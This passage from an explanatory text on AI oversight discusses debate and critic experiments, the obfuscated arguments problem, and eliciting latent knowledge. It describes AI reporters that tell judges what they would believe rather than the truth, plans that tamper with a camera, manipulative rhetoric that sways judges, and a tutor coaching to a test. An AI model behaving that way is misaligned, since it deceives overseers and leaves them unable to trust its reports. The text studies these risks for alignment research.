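Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge model evaluate code and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic improved the verdicts, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings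 can't establish a rule, but before training, a developer could easily test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

People may gain more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, recruiting them so that about half began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a consultant made no significant difference. Combining several readers' votes after the debate gave 62.5 per cent. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although this fall was just short of statistical significance. Even 62.5 per cent accuracy is a weak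 basis for a reward, though the debaters had no tool for verifying quotations.

Rhetoric also still works when an opponent is there to answer it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language models, so typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training against a judge also selects for whatever persuades the judge, and does so much more strongly.

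The theory of debate has its own difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits a claim into many parts and hides the flaw in one that is easy to state but very hard to refute. In prover-estimator debate, a proposed solution, one system assigns a probability to every part, and the other pursues the part whose estimate seems furthest off. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models on this game, starting with a one-billion-parameter model. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but results from models this small can't rule that out. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), earlier work had found provably correct debate rules only for limited classes of problems.

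The evidence for debate is strongest when the judge can check each disputed point against a source. In a dispute over whether a loan suits the buyer, the judge's decision would depend more on the debaters' rhetoric.

### Answers fitted to what the judge would believe

A judge with excellent help can still reward the wrong thing if the model has information that the judge can't get. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

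The developers therefore train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People who have seen the video supply the answers used in training. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out about the world into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and says that.

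The human simulator and the translator give the same answers and get the same score whenever people judge correctly, but the simulator scores higher whenever people are mistaken, so nothing in the training data favours the translator.

Improving the judge may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues suppose that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope, so that AI assistants help people understand as much as possible. Even then, the reporter could simulate the assisted person, and would still give wrong answers about anything that person could not understand. Such facts may exist because finding a pattern through training can take less work than explaining it. For example, a model that predicts how a protein folds may need far less training than one that can also explain why it folds that way.

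Suppose the mortgage assistant has learned from thousands of loans that an obscure combination of terms usually leaves the borrower unable to refinance, for reasons nobody has worked out. A translator would warn the buyer. A simulator would leave the warning out, because the adviser would find no basis for it in the file and mark it down. A held-out adviser with the same file would also mark it down. Neither adviser has made a careless mistake or heard a false statement. Yet the simulator would give the same reassuring explanation whether or not the danger was real, which makes the explanation manipulative under the definition used here.

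Christiano and colleagues agree that true answers from another source would help. They suggest having people tamper with the camera and record what they did, which would expose a reporter that copies an ordinary observer. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough observer could still pass, and would fail only on tampering no person could have understood.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider the worst case, rejecting a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. Their argument is therefore a reason not to treat a well-informed judge's approval as proof, but they leave open how often models behave like this. The argument has little force for questions that the contract answers. It becomes more serious as developers use AI systems on questions the system understands better than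 the best available judge.

### What a separate judge cannot know

These precautions concern whether the explanation is true. An explanation also has to make sense to a particular person, and a judge who isn't that person has to guess whether it did. If he sees only the text, he must give it the same score whether the buyer understood it or gave up after the first line.

Suppose half of the buyers have had a mortgage before. A technical explanation is clear to 90 per cent of these buyers but only 20 per cent of first-time buyers. A plain one is clear to 70 per cent of first-time buyers but only 60 per cent of experienced buyers, because it leaves out detail they want. An adviser who knows nothing about the buyer should prefer the plain explanation, which 65 per cent of all buyers will understand, against 55 per cent for the technical one. If he knew which kind of buyer he had, he could choose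 the explanation to suit, and 80 per cent would understand, 15 points more than with the plain explanation alone.

Telling the adviser beforehand whether the buyer has had a mortgage would recover all of this, without letting her reaction influence his score. But a profile can't show whether she will misread a word that most first-time buyers know, or be too worried about the deposit to take in the penalty. The LearnLM supervisors, for instance, often had to adjust the pace for impatient students.

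Debate doesn't remove this problem, because it tests whether the judge picks the right answer. A judge can do that without learning much about the subject, and a correct pick doesn't show that someone else would learn much either. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing understanding when they asked some readers about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. These readers got 58.4 per cent right, not significantly better than guessing.

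Giving the judge more information about the listener lets some effects of the explanation back into the judgment. If the adviser reads the buyer's reply, the assistant can again influence the adviser through it. If the buyer's answers to test questions set the reward, the assistant has a reason to coach her for the test, as the AI tutor did when it gave solutions away. The developers could instead test a sample of buyers on their payments and the penalty, but keep the results out of the reward. That would show whether the adviser's idea of a clear explanation matches what buyers understand, and the assistant would gain nothing by coaching them.
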